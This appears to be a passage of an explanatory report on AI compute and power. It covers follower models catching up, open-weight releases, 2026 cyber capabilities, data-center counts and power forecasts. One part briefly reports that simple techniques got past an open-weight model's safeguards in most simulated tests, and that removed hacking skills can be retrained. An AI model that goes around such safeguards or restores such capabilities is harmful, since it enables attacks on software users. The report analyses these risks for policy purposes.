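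Downloads shorten the wait even more for individuals. In the basic model, the hobbyist must wait until training becomes affordable, but when the secondary actor publishes its weights, the hobbyist gets the capability on the same day. Pilz, Heim and Brown discussed this route separately, along with theft and paid access. They warned that publishing weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. A company that rents out its model can still monitor users and cut them off. The warning was aimed mainly at frontier developers, but companies some months behind the frontier often make the release decisions that now determine the length of the interval.

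### Hacking and cryptography in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and do not share the flaws. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards several years from now, but will instead do so by the first half of 2027.

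As the 2023 paper recommended, two of the largest compute investors tested their models before release, found a danger, and warned the government while there was time to act. But both companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. The companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how much of the interval has already passed. This case also favored defense because a replacement already existed.

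The interval has already ended in an earlier case. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that within five months Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even so, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

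Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent measurements also find that open-weight models lag by months in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for the models it tested in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind the closed models.

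A few months may not be enough, since finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developer with $100,000 in the worked example had to wait 5.4 years, but an attacker using published weights doesn't have to wait that long or pay for training.

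Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly a follower can improve and how hard it is to hold a capability back. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks when the British and American institutes tested it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it rivaled the top American models on coding. The company cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

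Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model differs from K3 mainly in the later stages of training, where Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). So Moonshot's own compute probably accounts for much of the improvement, although copying may have contributed too. Everyone else could download the model from 4 November, and anyone with enough compute can try to restore the missing skills through further training.

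## Measuring data centers, AI supercomputers and their power demand

Nobody publishes a full list of who has enough compute to train or modify a leading model. Companies rarely disclose where their chips are, and governments know little about the chips. Three of Pilz's studies, published between 2023 and 2025, use public information to fill some of these gaps.

### Counting data centers

Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, describe how a data center works. The basic unit is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Servers sit in racks, which give them power and a network connection. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and the largest sites have their own substations to convert it. If the grid fails, batteries take over for a few minutes until diesel generators start. The computers use 70 to 90 percent of the electricity and turn it into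 heat. Most of the rest goes to cooling. Air or water carries the heat to chillers, or to towers that cool by evaporation.

About 60 percent of data centers belong to the organization that owns the computers inside. The other 40 percent are "colocation" sites, where a specialist company provides the building, power and cooling for other organizations' machines. In both, the owner of the computers may use them or rent them out over the internet, which is called cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the cloud market in 2023. The building, the chips and the AI model running on them can therefore belong to three different organizations.

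Pilz and Heim estimate that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers in 2023, of which 335 to 1,325 had a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW). Their best guess for the number above 10 MW is about 500. A data center of that size could at the time host a cluster for a major training run. A typical new data center had a capacity of 20 MW, cost $100 million to $200 million without the computers, and could power about 16,000 H100s, or fewer after accounting for cooling.

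They give 335 to 1,325 as a 70 percent confidence interval, but this range is probably too wide for 70 percent. They added the ends of two separate ranges, 110 to 225 sites above 100 MW and 225 to 1,100 sites between 10 and 100 MW. The total would reach either extreme only if both estimates were far off in the same direction.

The bigger weakness is that public data mostly covers smaller companies and colocation sites, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple build most of the large data centers. Information is therefore scarcest for the sites that matter most for AI. The study concentrates on the United States and Europe, and Pilz warns that its findings may not fully apply to China. The count also does not separate AI from other computing, and probably only a small fraction of the large sites held substantial AI clusters.

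The count also became outdated quickly. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021. That is more than Pilz and Heim thought existed in 2023, although developers may never finish some of them.

### From chips to gigawatts

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, which RAND published in January 2025, starts from chips instead of buildings. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim extrapolated the growing supply of AI chips and worked out how much power those chips would need. The formula that Pilz and colleagues used for individual systems a few months later shows how such a conversion works:

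power = power per chip × number of chips × server overhead × building overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying by 2.03 accounts for the other processors, storage and network switches, and multiplying by 1.10 accounts for cooling and electrical losses in a 2025 AI data center. The result is about 1.56 kilowatts per chip, or 312 MW for the 200,000 chips in Colossus. At the same rate, 10 gigawatts (GW) would power about 6.4 million H100s. Nvidia had shipped between 2.5 million and 4.5 million by the end of 2024.

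According to a RAND study, AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional power capacity in 2025 alone, more than Utah's total capacity. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), cites the study for a total of about 21 GW that year. The study's projected totals rise to 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, growth of 70 to 80 percent a year.

In a second extrapolation, based on the growth of training compute, a single training run could require 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW, the output of about eight nuclear reactors, by 2030.

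All these figures assume that chip supply and training compute keep growing exponentially, which the study doesn't claim will happen. That condition is hard to meet because customers who can't find electricity for more chips will eventually stop ordering them, which would limit supply. News coverage was imprecise in places. The headline of TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* goes on to compare this with the power Utah uses, but RAND compared it with the state's power capacity, and the 10 GW was only the amount added that year.

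The United States had the most AI compute, but slow permits and power shortages were delaying data center projects. The study warned that if companies built abroad instead, the country could lose part of its advantage and face a greater risk of theft. It suggested simpler permitting for power plants and transmission lines, along with more research on the bottlenecks. Two months later, Mahmood and colleagues addressed the subject in a public comment on the government's planned AI action plan.

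RAND's June 2026 brief *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends better federal planning and permitting, faster grid connections, and technology that lets existing power lines carry more electricity. It also proposes backup generation for emergencies and paying large users to cut their demand.

### Do power forecasts overshoot?

During the dot-com boom, some analysts predicted that the internet would use half of America's electricity within a decade, but its actual share was far smaller. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) describes how reports from consultants and investment advisers have amplified similar fears about AI. Forecasting errors can be expensive, because a utility that builds for a data center that never opens may pass the cost on to its other customers.

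Rhodium Group notes that forecasts overestimate demand when they count requests to connect to the grid. Developers may ask several utilities to connect the same project. Forecasts based on hardware shipments avoid this double counting because developers can install each chip only once. London Economics International (2025) used the same logic to check American demand forecasts against the number of chips the world can supply. RAND's method is therefore more reliable than counting requests, at least for the near term, but its result for 2030 depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

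Recent forecasts have tended to rise. Rhodium found that some new estimates of data center demand exceeded the highest estimates from a year earlier. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, raised its 2030 forecast for the United States by 55 to 65 percent.

Later estimates provide a check on RAND's totals, but they conflict about 2025. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper with Epoch AI, estimated American AI demand at only 5 GW in August 2025, as S&P Global reported. If the United States had half the world's AI capacity, the global total would be 10 GW, about half of RAND's projection for the year. But Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) gives a second-hand Epoch AI figure of about 30 GW worldwide in May 2026. Global capacity is unlikely to have tripled in nine months, so the two estimates probably count different things.

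The 30 GW figure is consistent with RAND's projection, because capacity would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to reach 68 GW by the end of 2027, close to the rate RAND assumed.

The 2030 total looks much too high compared with other forecasts. EPRI and Epoch AI expect AI power demand in the United States to pass 50 GW by then, which would imply a little over 100 GW worldwide if the United States accounts for half. Galileo Research also cites a forecast from the property firm JLL that all data centers, AI and non-AI, will reach 200 GW.

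Reaching RAND's 327 GW would also require growth close to the maximum that Pilz had earlier thought likely. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the whole industry drew about 45 GW. They thought that capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even with explosive demand for AI, because of shortages of specialized equipment, grid connections and suitable sites. Even if ordinary data centers did not grow at all, adding 327 GW by 2030 would take growth of about 35 percent a year for seven years. The comparison is rough because the 45 GW is actual consumption and the 327 GW is capacity. Equipment is still scarce, and Galileo Research puts the wait for a transformer at more than three years.

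### Tracking the largest systems

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Pilz wrote with James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Heim, measures individual systems. To qualify, a system had to use AI chips, be on a single campus, and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system when it opened. The threshold rises as the leading systems become more powerful, so a system that would have qualified in 2019 might be too small if it opened in 2025.

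The team ran automated web searches covering successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025. A language model read more than 20,000 websites and picked out about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They added entries from existing lists and from two Chinese-language analysts. The paper doesn't describe the search for Chinese systems, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports later lost their content or began to carry malware.

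The final dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 onward. To estimate growth, the researchers fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The table compares these trends with the growth from Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, to Colossus, which led in March 2025.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, 2025 | Yearly growth between the two | Fitted yearly growth | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
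|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.9× | 2.5× | 2 × 10²² |
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2 million |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 1.7× | 2.0× | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.8× | 1.9× | $200 billion |

A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. Summit had 27,648 chips, each capable of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which matches the 10¹⁸ figure elsewhere in the paper.

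The fitted performance trend combines a 1.6-fold yearly increase in the number of chips with a 1.6-fold yearly increase in the speed of each chip. Power grew more slowly than performance because newer chips do about a third more work per watt each year.

Power demand grew more slowly between the two record holders, Summit and Colossus, than across the top ten as a group, because Summit was unusually large for its time. If demand grows from Colossus's 300 MW at that slower rate, the leading system will need a little over 4 GW in June 2030, less than half the paper's forecast.

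Much of the data is also estimated. Owners reported power figures for only 15 percent of the systems, and the team calculated the rest with the formula above. The reported and calculated figures agree closely where both exist. Hardware costs are less certain because large buyers negotiate private discounts, and the actual cost could be three times the estimate or a third of it.

### Has the doubling continued?

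If the leading system's power demand had doubled every year from 300 MW in March 2025, it would have reached about 850 MW by September 2026 and 950 MW by early November. In September, Epoch AI put the largest data center, Colossus 2, at 946 MW. Its owner, now called SpaceXAI, also owns the original Colossus. By 6 November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken Colossus 2 with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

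These figures are not quite comparable. Epoch AI counts only "IT power", which supplies the computing hardware, while the 300 MW for Colossus includes cooling. Without cooling and electrical losses, Colossus needed about 284 MW, so the trend predicts about 800 MW for September and 900 MW for November. The actual leaders were 15 to 18 percent above these predictions. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the difference is within the margin of error.

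The leading system's computing capacity has grown faster than the paper projected. The paper's extrapolation was 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus at 760,000 by late May. By Epoch AI's count, the leading system's capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the paper. The difference may be partly due to definitions, since Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometers apart as one data center, while the paper requires them to be on a single campus.

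The two leaders of November 2026 also show why power is an imperfect measure of compute. New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2, but in June Epoch AI expected it to have about 820,000 H100-equivalents that month, against 1.1 million for Colossus 2 in July. Pilz and Heim warned in 2023 that megawatts are a crude proxy because some chips perform much more computation per watt than others.

RAND projected that a single site would reach 1 GW by 2028, and one did about two years early. That doesn't mean a single training run has used all of that power, since a large data center can run many jobs at once.

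The 2030 projections are harder to judge. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW by then, a range that includes both RAND's 8 GW and the supercomputer study's 9 GW. It calculates the growth in power demand by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of training runs, since a longer run needs fewer chips at a time. At the rates Pilz and colleagues report, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 1.34-fold and run length 1.4-fold, so power demand grows about 2.2-fold a year. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW of IT power when developers finish it in 2028.

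Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit growth before money or chips do. When they wrote, no known industrial facility used several gigawatts. But companies can avoid needing one giant site by splitting a training run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

### Who owns the compute

In 2019, companies owned less than 40 percent of the performance in the dataset. By 2025, they owned about 80 percent, while the share owned by governments and universities had fallen from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for leading public systems. El Capitan, the largest public system, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus. Companies also build many more systems because they both train models and run them for customers.

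This is one of the study's most reliable findings, even though the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments usually announce their machines and companies often don't, so the true corporate share is probably higher than the dataset shows. The shift worsens the shortage of compute for academics. Pilz and colleagues worry that governments will know less about what companies can do, and suggest requiring companies to report their largest systems.

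The national shares are less certain. The United States had about 75 percent of the performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. But in H100-equivalents, the United States had 850,000 and China 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

The two ratios differ because of how the paper converts systems into H100-equivalents. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which uses longer numbers. The paper takes each system's speed in the shortest format its chips support and divides by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100.

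Dividing the 16-bit totals by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 920,000 H100s for the United States and 190,000 for China. The paper's conversion lowers the American figure by about 8 percent and the Chinese figure by more than 40 percent, which suggests that most of the Chinese capacity had no recorded 8-bit advantage. Missing information may explain some of the larger drop for China, since Chinese announcements often omit the chip type or number format. The 16-bit ratio better reflects how most developers trained models during the study period, but the ratio from the paper's conversion becomes more relevant as training moves to 8-bit formats.

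Gaps in coverage could matter more than the choice of measure. If the dataset included 20 percent of American capacity and 10 percent of Chinese capacity, the true 16-bit ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be about 2.4 to one. If those percentages were reversed, it would be 9.6 to one. The team checked its Chinese total against an outside estimate and found coverage of 10 to 20 percent between 2020 and 2024, but had no comparable national estimate for the United States. Coverage also varied by company, from 43 percent of Meta's chips to none of Apple's.

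Evidence from individual sites also points to a large American lead. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page summarizes a November 2026 report on Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.
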